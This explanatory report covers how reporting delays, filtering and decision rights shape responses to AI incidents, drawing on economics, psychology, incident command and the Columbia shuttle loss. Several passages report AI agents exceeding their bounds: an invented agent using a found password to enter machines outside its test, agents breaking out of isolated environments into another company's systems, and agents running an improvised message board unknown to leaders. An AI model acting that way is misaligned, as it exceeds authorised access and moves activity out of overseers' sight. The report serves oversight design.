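# How information flow and centralised decision-making affect responses to emerging AI incidents

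## From first observation to action: the steps of an incident response

Incident response means noticing that a system is going wrong, finding out what is happening, and stopping it before the damage spreads. The practice developed in computer security and the emergency services, and companies that build artificial intelligence now have their own response plans. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or leaves its authorised bounds in a way that could cause harm. How well people respond depends a good deal on how information moves between them, because the person who first sees a problem seldom has the authority to stop it, and the news usually passes through one or two other people before it reaches someone who does.

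### Five steps, and what goes wrong between them

In a hypothetical case, a company is testing an AI agent, a language model that runs commands and uses software tools without a person approving each action. At four o'clock on a Tuesday afternoon, an engineer reading the logs notices that the agent has entered a machine outside its test, using a password from a file it had no reason to open. Only a vice-president can stop the test. The engineer writes to her team lead at half past four. He reads the message on Wednesday morning and forwards it to the department head without the sentence about the password, which he considers a minor detail. The department head adds the incident to a list of open matters as a minor misconfiguration. The vice-president reads the list at four on Wednesday afternoon and sees no cause for concern. At six she happens to talk to the engineer, hears about the password,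 and realises that the agent is gaining access beyond its test. She orders a stop at half past six, and by seven an operator has disconnected the machines from the network.

The engineer's reading of the logs is the observation. The reporting step runs from her message to the line on the vice-president's list. Recognition occurs when someone understands what an observation means, and at this company it came 26 hours after the observation. The decision followed half an hour later, and then containment. Containment is action that keeps an incident from growing before anyone has understood or repaired its cause. The engineer's message was an early signal, which is an observation made before the main harm that would have justified a response if the people above her had recognised its meaning. Passing such a report to someone with more authority is called escalation.

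Delay is the time between an observation and its arrival with someone who can act on it. In this case it was 24 hours, most of which the report spent in an inbox overnight and the rest at the next two handovers. Filtering happens during the report step, when someone passing on the report leaves out part of what the observer saw, as the team lead did with the password. Distortion happens at the same step, when someone changes the report's meaning or apparent seriousness, as the department head did by using the word "minor". People have reasons for softening bad news, and often good reasons for shortening it. Even a prompt, complete and accurate report does not guarantee recognition, because its reader may not see what it means.

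Decision rights are the formal authority to make a given decision, such as stopping a run or notifying an affected party. Stop authority is the narrower right to halt an activity at once without asking anyone higher. If the engineer had held stop authority, she could have contained the incident on Tuesday and explained later. But she and everyone else with that authority would also have made some needless stops.

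Standard guidance divides a response differently. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides it into Detect, Respond and Recover, supported by three preparatory functions, Govern, Identify and Protect. The previous edition, from 2012, ran from preparation through detection and analysis to containment, eradication and recovery, and ended with a review. Both editions put observation and recognition together under detection and treat reporting as one task among many. That is reasonable for a security team whose members work side by side, but it makes it harder to see the period in which the invented company lost 24 of its 27 hours. The current guide does keep a useful distinction between an event, which is any observable occurrence,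 and an incident, which often takes further analysis to establish.

Response procedures are less settled for AI. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research, who ranked playbooks for responding to AI security incidents as the third most cost-effective thing to work on.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody may be in a position to observe an incident in the first place. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested eight escalation criteria against ten AI incidents and variations on them. They traced the failures to three layers: the data that somebody holds, the definitions that sort those data into kinds of harm, and the triggers for reporting a classified harm. A gap in an earlier layer affects the later ones, so a threshold is useless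 if nobody holds the data to check it. They also describe harms that don't fit a sequence of steps. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An engineer would not discover this from a single log entry. For conditions of this kind, Gomez and colleagues propose that developers watch for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm, and report that change.

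When an incident is a discrete event, automation can make the first and last steps of the response very short. In September 2026 an OpenAI model reached the live internet from an environment that the company had meant to isolate. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, monitoring systems flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model's output ended at most 35 seconds after the instruction to stop. All these figures come from OpenAI, and they don't cover the middle of the sequence, where someone has to work out what a flag means and whether it justifies a stop.

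That middle part can be slow even when the report is perfect. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes "decision inertia" among the commanders of emergency services at major incidents. Commanders with too little information put off deciding until more arrives, which it may never do, while those with too much cannot pick out what matters. People also tend to expect more regret from an action that turns out badly than from a failure to act, and a commander without a deadline feels less need to commit. Meanwhile, the incident may grow. Because the report has already arrived, this lost time is not delay in the sense above, and faster reporting will not reduce it.

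### Who holds which role at an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI's publications show how one such company divides the roles in incident response. Research teams run the experiments and know what normal behaviour looks like, security staff investigate intrusions, and on-call staff answer alerts at any hour. The first notice of an incident can also come from outside these teams, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press as possible sources. Response teams then investigate the incident and, if necessary, contain it.

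In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI later wrote that responders called in by its most severe alerts now have limited authority to end the experiments concerned. The company also promised to clarify who decides whether to pause or terminate an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. This suggests that in July, staff could not always tell who was responsible for these decisions.

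The chain is longer and slower higher up. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, its rules for models with dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising this framework, but the group and the committee still appear in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November. This chain suits decisions about whether to release a model, which can usually wait a week, but it is poorly suited to the invented engineer's question. Nelson and colleagues note that the decision on drastic measures, such as shutting down a critical service, may rest with leaders. They also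 note that most written response policies set out roles and authorities, such as who may disconnect or shut down equipment.

Outside evaluators can observe and report. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes November 2026 agreements that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to unfinished models, source code, monitoring systems and the staff responsible, as each evaluation requires. Apollo Research will assess whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect it. The evaluators can publish their findings, but the agreements as ITPro describes them do not give them the power to halt a run.

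Regulators are usually the last to hear about an incident. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a state law on the most capable models, require developers to report certain incidents, but Gomez and colleagues note that in most cases both laws require a report only after harm has occurred. A developer may see a model give a user dangerous help and never learn whether the user caused harm with it.

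### Centralised information and centralised decisions

People use "centralised" for two arrangements. Centralised information means that reports from all parts of an organisation come together in one place, regardless of who then decides. Centralised decision-making means that a few people at the top or at a head office have the right to make decisions. An organisation can have either without the other, as four versions of the invented company show.

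| | Central decisions | Local decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Central information | All alerts go to one operations room, and only the vice-president may stop a test. | All alerts go to one operations room, and each team may stop its own test. |
| Local information | Each team keeps its alerts to itself, and only the vice-president may stop a test. | Each team keeps its alerts to itself and may stop its own test. |

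The company in the story combined local information with central decisions, so the one person who could act depended on what others chose to tell her. OpenAI came close to this in early July 2026, when its on-call staff had identified an improvised message board among its agents but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it. Promising that senior people will be involved does not solve the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 10 per cent for its escalation procedures because the developer described senior decision-makers taking part throughout but set out no escalation procedure as such.

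When information is gathered in one place, someone can connect observations that look harmless separately. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider may detect an attack sooner than any of its customers because it can compare events across all of them, and they recommend that an organisation with several response teams join them in a single body that shares information. The disadvantage is the overload that CREST describes. The argument for making decisions centrally is that a stop may affect teams the observer has never heard of, and that a team that wants its results has a motive to let its own test run on. The disadvantages are that a report takes time to go up three levels and loses detail at each.

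"Centralised governance" can refer to a company, a public agency or a state. In a company, the centre is the senior executives. In the British emergency services, strategic commanders set the objectives, tactical commanders set the limits within which crews may use their resources, and operational commanders carry out those plans. In a state, the centre may be a ministry that decides whether a city can announce an outbreak of disease. Whether a decision counts as central also depends on the scale. If only the chief executive may shut down a model, that decision is central within the company, but a government looking at ten such companies would see ten local decisions.

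### What a delay costs

How much harm a delay adds depends on how the harm develops in the meantime. In the simplest case, harm grows steadily, and the added harm is the rate multiplied by the length of the delay. All the figures that follow are invented. If the agent copies 50 private files an hour, it copies 100 files during a two-hour delay and 1,200 during a 24-hour delay.

Other incidents feed on themselves, for example when each machine that the agent enters holds passwords to more machines. Harm that doubles every T hours grows during the delay by a factor of

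2^(delay/T).

With a doubling time T of six hours, a two-hour delay multiplies the harm by 2^(2/6), or about 1.3, and a 24-hour delay multiplies it by 2^(24/6), or 16. An agent that controlled ten machines when the engineer saw it would control about 13 after two hours and 160 after 24. If it instead gained ten machines every six hours, it would also control about 13 after two hours, but only 50 after 24. In the doubling case, the three hours that the vice-president and the operator needed after the report arrived multiply the harm by a further factor of about 1.4, whether the report was fast or slow.

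Doubling cannot go on for ever. If the network has only 100 machines, the agent has all of them after about 20 hours and further delay costs nothing more. Nor does a two-hour report help much if the harm is complete within the first minute. Between those limits, the doubling time decides how much a delay matters:

| Harm doubles every | Growth during a 2-hour delay | Growth during a 24-hour delay |
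|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 times | about 17 million times |
| 6 hours | 1.3 times | 16 times |
| 24 hours | 1.06 times | 2 times |
| 1 week | 1.01 times | 1.1 times |

The value of a fast report therefore depends on how fast the incident grows. Cutting the delay from 24 hours to two reduces the harm by about a tenth if the harm doubles weekly, and by more than nine tenths if it doubles every six hours.

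## Why reports arrive late, thinned or altered: models and experiments

In the invented company, two people passed the engineer's report up to the vice-president, and both changed it. Economists and psychologists have studied losses of this kind since the 1960s. The economists mostly built models, which work out what follows from a set of assumptions, and the psychologists mostly ran laboratory experiments with little at stake. There is less evidence from inside companies. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015) wrote in *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* that little was still known about how a hierarchy affects managers' willingness to pass information upward.

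### Loss through layers

A report can lose most of its content even if everyone who handles it is honest. The economist Anthony Downs (1967), in *Inside Bureaucracy*, gave an example that he took from Gordon Tullock, a pioneer of the economic study of politics. Suppose that a report passes through six people on its way to the top, and that each passes on half of what he or she receives. The share that arrives is

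(1/2)^6 = 1/64,

or about 1.6 per cent. If each person instead keeps 90 per cent, a little over half arrives. Tullock compared the process to the children's game of "whispering down the lane", a phrase that Haeffele and Hobson, in *Inside Leviathan*, pick out from his work.

People condense reports because their superiors have limited time. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* cites Downs for the rule that the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can hear from. A vice-president with an hour a day for reports can read six ten-minute reports or sixty one-minute ones.

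The arithmetic can overstate the loss, because it assumes that all the facts in a report are equally valuable and that each person discards half of them at random. A competent summary keeps the facts that matter most. Ten pages of logs can shrink to "the agent used a password it found to enter a machine outside its test", and that sentence can go through six people unchanged. Important facts are at risk when the person making the cuts cannot tell which details matter, like the team lead who thought the password was minor.

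The simple calculation can be far off for a real hierarchy. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, counted the layers of senior executives in the US department responsible for the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. There were 10 when the department was founded and 18 by the winter of 1998, when a spying scandal at the laboratory became public. If each of 17 handovers had halved the information, one part in 131,072 would have reached the top. But by Brookings' account, many people in Washington had already heard about the laboratory's vulnerabilities, and the difficulty was finding anyone who could be held responsible for acting on them.

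Honest people also change the meaning of what they pass on. An essay at Econlib describes a lecturer who called a Massachusetts blizzard a "hurricane with snow" when speaking to students in Louisiana. The students understood how serious the storm was, but someone who heard the phrase from them without the context might think it had been a tropical storm. *Communication and its constraints on the structure of organisations* reports that when researchers passed spoken information along a series of people, some distortions produced the exact opposite of the intended effect.

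The audience people expect can also affect what they remember. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) describe an experiment in which Schramm and Danielson gave people arguments for and against lowering the voting age, as material for a speech contest. Some believed the contest's sponsor favoured the change, and others believed the sponsor opposed it. A week later, they remembered more of the arguments that supported the sponsor's supposed view. A manager who expects to brief an executive keen on a launch may likewise leave out some of the reasons against it because they have forgotten them.

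Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* models an organisation that has to process information while conditions change. In the model, each level adds delay, until in a large enough hierarchy the top office costs more than its work is worth. The best size for the hierarchy shrinks as conditions change faster, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic of doubling harm.

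Organisations keep their layers partly because larger organisations can collect more information. The Econlib essay argues that as a bureaucracy grows, it gathers more information but transmits it less reliably, so an intermediate size is best. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), Downs argued that distortions often accumulate from level to level, leaving senior officials with a picture that is too optimistic and shaped by their own preconceptions. He suggested that these officials need duplicate channels and ways to bypass the intermediate levels, even if these look wasteful, to check what the official channel delivers.

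### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published the classic experiment in 1970. Each of 36 participants was working on what seemed to be a deodorant comparison when an experimenter came in and announced that another participant, Glenn Lester, should call home at once. In some sessions the experimenter said there was very good news for him, and in others very bad news. Once the experimenters had left, an actor playing Lester walked in.

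Thirty-five of the 36 participants told Lester that he had a message, but 82 per cent also told him the news was good when it was, while only 26 per cent told him when it was bad. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, nine people in the good-news sessions gave him the whole message as soon as he came in, compared with two in the bad-news sessions, although both groups felt equally responsible for passing it on. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". An incident report can fail in the same way if it mentions an event but omits the reason for alarm.

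Later experiments reproduced the effect. For *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (2008), Dibble had one member of each of 165 pairs tell the other a high or low score on a sham test. Those with a low score to report waited longer before speaking, whether the other person was a close friend or a stranger. The videotapes showed that those reporting scores questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. Staff make the same mistake when they doubt a detector only if it signals trouble. Another of Dibble's experiments, with 114 participants, added a middling score and found that both reluctance and delay rose as scores fell.

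Psychologists disagree about why people are reluctant to pass on bad news. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson found that people were slow to give a bad test result only when they believed the test-taker could see them, which suggests they were protecting their image. The 2013 paper on Dibble's experiment, *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers*, also favours this explanation. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a later experiment with 309 people, instead points to a private fear of distressing the recipient. The motive matters when designing a reporting system because anonymity protects the sender's image without sparing the recipient's feelings. In the later experiment, reluctance was about the same whether the recipient got in touch face to face, by text message or by email, so moving reports to a chat channel may not help much.

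Unlike the participants in the deodorant study, an engineer who finds an intrusion has a duty to report it. But field studies suggest that the reluctance to share bad news also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities as if someone had lost them. People were more likely to send on a postcard with good news than one with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. Dibble also cites a study of an agency for disabled people, where staff took longer to tell people that aid had been refused than that it had been granted.

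The closest evidence on silence at work is a survey that Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani published in 1986. They asked more than 300 clerical and managerial employees of a large public utility, across eight ranks, about four ways of altering what they told their supervisors: passing on only part of what they received, stressing some points over others in a summary, withholding useful information, and changing its content. According to The Decision Lab's summary, employees distorted less if they trusted their supervisor and found them supportive, and more if they were unsure what their job required. These self-reports can't establish causation, but they fit the common-sense view that a company gets fuller reports if staff know whose job it is to report and don't expect to suffer for it.

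### When the sender wants a different decision

A team lead may also deliberately slant a report because he wants a milder response than his superior would choose. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows the facts and a receiver decides what to do. The sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver cannot check it, but she knows how far his wishes differ from hers.

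Suppose an incident's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The vice-president wants a response equal to the severity. The team lead wants one ten points lower, because a strong response would delay his project. For both, the loss from a wrong response grows with the square of the error. If the vice-president took the team lead's figures at face value, he would report a severity of 70 as 60. She knows this and would add ten, so he would subtract twenty, and she could not believe any exact figure he gave.

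He can credibly choose between two words at most. When he says "minor", she infers a severity between 0 and 70 and responds at the midpoint, 35. When he says "serious", she infers 70 to 100 and responds at 85. At a severity of exactly 70 he would like a response of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so he doesn't care which word he uses. Below 70 he does better with "minor" and above it with "serious", so neither of them has a reason to behave differently.

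The vice-president's estimates are right on average, but she can't tell an incident of severity 5 from one of severity 65, because the lead uses the same word for both. How much detail she loses depends on the size of his bias. With a bias of two points, he can use at most five grades. The lowest covers everything from 0 to 36, and the highest covers only 96 to 100. With a bias of 25 points or more, she learns nothing from his reports. Real biases may be large, as in Wuhan during the first weeks of COVID-19, when hospitals needed local officials' permission to report cases.

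The result assumes that the receiver cannot check the report. If the engineer's log is attached, the lead has much less room to distort it. It also helps if the person reporting does not answer to someone with a stake in what the report says. In a related model, the economist Eric Rasmusen finds that a biased party who collects and conveys information through an intermediary does best when he cannot secretly pass his bias on. A research team may therefore benefit from monitoring staff it cannot influence, because others will then believe a report that clears the team.

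In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein extended the model to ask when the person who holds the right to decide should give it to the informed person instead of asking for a report. If the vice-president in the example lets the lead decide, every response is ten points too low. If she asks him for a report and decides herself, her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 18 points, because she has only two words to go on. She should therefore let him decide, even though she will disagree with every decision he makes. This holds for any bias up to about 29 points. Beyond that, she does better to ignore him and always choose a response of 50.

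Dessein's model supports delegating incident decisions only if the principal can delegate the decision without later overriding it, and if she gives it to the person who has the information. Delegating to the department head would fail the second condition, because the department head depends on the team lead's account. A team biased towards mild responses might also let a dangerous test continue. Stop authority partly addresses this risk because it can let the engineer halt the test without letting her or her team lead prevent anyone else from halting it.

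### One approval or two

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, is relevant to how many people should have to agree before a test stops. It compares two ways of organising fallible reviewers who select investment projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if one reviewer and then another approves it. In what they call a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects can still go to the other, so a single approval is enough.

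The same calculation works for stops. Suppose that two reviewers each approve a justified stop with probability 0.8 and an unjustified one with probability 0.1, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of a justified stop | Chance of a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Both must approve | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Either may approve | 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96 | 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19 |

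If both must approve a stop, the company almost never stops without cause but misses 36 per cent of the incidents it should have stopped. If either can approve one alone, it misses 4 per cent but makes 19 times as many needless stops. Which rule is better depends on which mistake is worse.

In most companies a request to stop something goes up a chain of command, so the strict rule applies even if nobody chose it. Each person in the chain can block a stop by refusing or not answering, much as engineers' requests for images of the damaged space shuttle Columbia in 2003 never reached a proper decision. With three such approvals, the chance of a justified stop falls to 0.51, before counting the harm that accumulates while the request waits. Under stop authority, by contrast, a test continues only while nobody who holds that authority objects. This authority can be spread too widely, because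 five people of the same ability who can each stop a test will almost never miss an incident but will halt 41 per cent of the harmless cases.

The same reasoning supports letting one person stop a test but requiring two to restart it, because the dangerous error when deciding whether to restart is a mistaken restart.

Real reviewers are less independent than the calculation assumes. Two people who look at the same incomplete dashboard will tend to make the same mistake, and when they do, a second reviewer changes little under either rule. Reviewers also react to each other. *Communication In Organizations* describes Koh's model, in which the second person in a hierarchy knows that the first has approved and therefore applies a lower standard. That makes the strict rule somewhat less strict than the table suggests.

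### The case for the centre

An engineer who can stop her own test cannot see what is happening in the rest of the company. Suppose an AI agent holds passwords to machines run by three teams. If only one team disconnects its machines, the agent carries on using the others. If one team changes a shared password while another restores an old backup, the old password may work again. A team that hurriedly wipes a machine can destroy the record investigators need to trace the agent to the other two teams' machines. Someone has to decide the order of these steps, and that person needs reports from all three teams and the power to overrule any of them.

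In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek model a company with two divisions, each run by a manager who alone knows its local conditions. Each division's decision has to suit those conditions and fit the other division's decision. Under central control, both managers report to headquarters, which decides for both divisions. Under local control, the managers talk to each other and then decide separately.

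Central control works better than local control when division managers care mainly about their own divisions and coordination matters enough. But as coordination becomes more important, managers exaggerate more to headquarters, because they expect it to sacrifice their local needs. They also talk more frankly to each other, because each depends on what the other does. Local control can therefore work better even when coordination is very important, provided the managers care enough about the company as a whole. The case for central control is strongest when a measure would disrupt one team but mostly protect others, such as taking a shared network offline.

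The emergency services developed their own answer, the incident command system. Boersma and Wolbers (2021), in *Foundations of Responsive Crisis Management*, trace it to California in the early 1970s, when the organisations fighting a series of wildfires had trouble working together. It has since become the standard in the United States for everything from house fires to terrorist attacks. An incident commander has officers for safety, liaison with other organisations and public information. Below them are sections for operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration, which the commander can add or drop as the incident grows or shrinks. The system limits how many people one supervisor directs, requires everyone to use the same terms, and allows command to pass from one person to another.

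This centralises decisions in a temporary centre, set up for the incident and usually close to it. Information is centralised too, in a "common operational picture", a display that the organisations involved share. Boersma and Wolbers distinguish two views of how to produce such a picture. In the dominant view, which they call the warehouse, someone collects all the information, combines it and distributes it in one unambiguous form. In the other, the trading zone, the people involved have to debate what the information means. The trading zone seems closer to what an AI incident requires, because someone can read an accurate log entry without understanding it.

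The evidence on incident command is mixed. Boersma and Wolbers cite studies in which the system worked best when few organisations were involved and staff were well trained and experienced. It did worse when responders kept to routines that no longer fitted the crisis, or when many organisations without experience of the system had to cooperate. Some police forces objected that it conflicted with the autonomy officers normally have on the street. An AI company that has never rehearsed a response with its cloud provider would probably have the same problems, regardless of its formal structure.

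Research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents, suggests how a strong centre and local authority can coexist. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied US aircraft carriers for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). A carrier has a strict hierarchy, and its officers plan the day's flying. But when the work becomes fast or dangerous, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, regardless of rank. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately if they see a danger. Superiors may review the decision later, but they don't punish the sailor if it was wrong.

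These findings are encouraging for stop authority, but carrier crews train constantly and know their equipment well, whereas staff at an AI developer may be watching a model whose behaviour nobody has seen before. The researchers also chose organisations for their good records and did not systematically compare them with similar organisations that failed, so it is hard to say how much these practices contributed to those records.

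### Hindsight and false alarms

Early signals are easier to recognise after an incident than before it, so finding one that somebody ignored, as people usually can, proves less than it appears to. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) explains why, using the Japanese attack on the American fleet in December 1941. American intelligence was reading Japan's diplomatic messages and had plenty of evidence that an attack was coming somewhere. In September, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay within Pearl Harbor. This looked like an obvious warning after the attack, but at the time it was one message among a great many, including Japanese reports on shipping at other ports and signs that pointed to attacks elsewhere. Wohlstetter called the irrelevant material "noise" and argued that a signal stands out clearly from it only once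 people know what happened.

Her objection applies to the idea of an early signal. Someone who knows the outcome can pick out the one log entry that fits it and forget the thousand others that looked similar. A fairer test is to ask how many such entries the person reading the log saw that month, and what acting on all of them would have required.

Suppose that the reviewers in the table above handle 1,000 alerts a year, ten of which come from real incidents. If either reviewer may order a stop, they stop 9.6 of the real incidents on average, along with about 188 harmless tests. Only about one stop in twenty is justified, although each reviewer is right most of the time. If both must approve a stop, they stop 6.4 real incidents and about ten harmless tests. A manager who saw 188 needless interruptions in a year might well conclude that the staff were panicking and take away their authority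 to order stops.

Whether she would be right depends on how much time or work each stop loses. The permissive rule catches 3.2 more incidents than the strict rule but causes 178 more needless stops, or about 56 for each extra incident. If a stop is a ten-minute pause and the test then resumes where it left off, 56 stops take a little over nine hours of testing time, and most real incidents are worse than that. If each stop instead destroyed a week's work, 56 would destroy more than a year's work, and only a grave incident would justify the permissive rule. Even short stops don't justify halting the test at every one of the 1,000 alerts, which would catch the remaining 0.4 incidents at a rate of about 2,000 needless stops per incident.

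Needless stops do further harm that the calculation leaves out, because people who deal with many false alarms start to dismiss them, and the reviewers' 0.8 would then fall. Some stops also cannot be undone. Cutting off a service that a hospital relies on may do harm within minutes, and deleting a compromised machine permanently destroys evidence. The permissive rule therefore suits pauses that lose little and can be reversed, while the case for requiring a second or senior approval is stronger for measures that are irreversible.

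## The Columbia shuttle, 2003: engineers' requests that did not reach a decision

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, while returning from 16 days in orbit, and all seven of its crew died. Foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing during launch, and hot gas entered through the damage during re-entry. Engineers at NASA, the US space agency, saw the strike on film the day after launch and spent much of the flight trying to get photographs of the wing. Taking photographs was an easy precaution that would not have committed NASA to any further action, but it needed senior approval, and the engineers never got a direct answer. The official inquiry, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), reconstructs their requests, in places hour by hour.

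### A familiar problem and an unusual strike

A shuttle took off attached to a large external tank, which was insulated with foam to keep it cold. NASA's design rules said the tank must shed no debris, because the orbiter, the part that carried the crew, had a fragile heat shield. Tiles covered the orbiter's underside, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) covered the front edges of its wings. But debris hit the orbiter on every flight, leaving an average of 143 marks in its tiles. As flights kept landing safely, managers came to see foam as a maintenance issue.

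In October 2002 a large piece broke off the left bipod ramp, a foam wedge where the tank joined the orbiter, and damaged a booster rocket. Photo analysts recommended classifying this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have obliged NASA to fix the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers asked for a study instead, and let its due date slip until after Columbia's flight. The Board saw a parallel with the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, after managers treated earlier flights with eroded seals as evidence of safety.

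Columbia took off on the morning of 16 January, and 82 seconds later foam from the same ramp hit its left wing. Nobody on the ground or aboard noticed (NASA, 2011). Analysts found the strike on film the next morning, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. One had lost track of the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The analysts had never seen such a large piece hit so late in a launch, and they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

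### Three requests and one cancellation

Bob Page, who chaired the photo analysts, made the first request on Friday 17 January. He went to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to ask for military images. Hale agreed to look into it but did not call the military until the following Wednesday.

The manager on duty in the engineering support room noted that there was "no rush on this issue", but engineers at Boeing, a contractor, worked through the holiday weekend anyway. They belonged to an improvised group called the Debris Assessment Team. NASA's procedures provided for a "tiger team" in such cases, with defined duties and a place under the shuttle managers, but nobody gave this group that status. The group had a deadline of 24 January and almost no other guidance. The Mission Management Team, which ran the flight under Linda Ham, should have met every day, but it met five times in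 16 days and not at all between 17 and 21 January. On the Sunday of the holiday weekend, Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield and the debris team's co-chair, emailed a manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, but he got no reply.

The second request came on Tuesday 21 January from Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor for most shuttle operations. His staff on the debris team were worried. White phoned Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration, and Austin phoned a military liaison office to ask what it would take to get images. Austin stressed that he was only gathering information.

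That afternoon the whole debris team agreed to ask for images, and Rocha emailed the third request to Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering department at Johnson Space Center. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" he wrote. Such requests usually went through the engineering support room to Ham's team. The debris team avoided that route largely because managers from those two groups had taken no part in its work. Because the request bypassed the usual route, shuttle managers saw the images as something engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed.

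Hale made his call on Wednesday morning, and US Strategic Command began looking for equipment that could photograph the shuttle. Austin then told Ham what he and Hale had done. Ham asked several senior colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. They said they had none and knew of no official request. At 8:30, within 90 minutes of the search starting, NASA's liaison officer cancelled it and told the military that NASA had found resources of its own.

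Ham did not ask the debris team, and later said publicly that she had not known its members wanted images. She also doubted that images would help. At Tuesday's meeting she had said of the strike that "there is not much we can do about it", and she worried that turning the shuttle for the cameras would interrupt its experiments. Managers believed the pictures would be poor. But nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could see, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had asked.

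The engineers heard only that the answer was no. They thought their own request had been refused, although the answer was partly a response to the steps Hale had taken for Page. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his managers. On Thursday a flight controller offered to try another route. Rocha declined because the same managers would have had to agree. The controller still raised the matter with a flight director, who checked with a colleague and then called it "a dead issue". On 29 January a senior official at headquarters accepted an offer of military images, but only at low priority, and none were taken.

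In this case, decision-making was centralised but information was not. Three requests for the same photographs went through separate channels, and the person who stopped them did not know they came from the people analysing the damage.

### Proving a "mandatory" need

A contractor's manager had told Pam Madera, the debris team's other co-chair, that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". The team discussed this on Wednesday afternoon and concluded that it could not show such a need. When investigators later asked what the phrase meant, most members shrugged.

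The engineers wanted images to find out how bad the damage was, but to get them they had to show that the damage was bad. NASA normally required the people who wanted to fly to prove that it was safe, but as the Board points out, the engineers now had to prove that it was unsafe. When a tile expert pressed Boeing's analysts for further reasons for wanting images, they could add only that images would at least let them know what had happened if something went terribly wrong.

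Managers cannot pursue every worry, so they need some way to turn down requests. But how much proof they require should depend on the action requested. If the engineers had put the chance of fatal damage at 2 per cent, that might have been too low to justify sending up a second shuttle and risking its crew, but it would easily have justified interrupting some experiments to take photographs. The "mandatory need" rule held a request for photographs to a standard suited to launching a second shuttle. A more reasonable test would have been whether the images could change what NASA did next. Ham's belief that nothing could be done was a serious objection under that test, but she didn't have anyone check it.

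### How the uncertainty shrank

Boeing's engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a formula for how deep debris will penetrate a tile:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × r^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, and ρ is its density. V is its speed at right angles to the tile, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and r are the tile's strength and density. The 0.0195 comes from experiments, so the formula is only known to work for debris like the pieces used in them, the largest of which had a volume of three cubic inches. The Board put Columbia's foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of that piece, and the engineers at the time thought it might be 640 times. The man who ran the calculation had used Crater twice before and doubted that it suited the case.

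The Crater formula predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in tests and did not account for the tile's tougher bottom layer, but the test results were a sound reason only for small debris. For the RCC panels, the team used a similar formula that engineers had calibrated with ice. It predicted penetration at angles above 15 degrees, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The team judged that the foam would not get through because foam is less dense than ice. Some members were uncomfortable with this judgment, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

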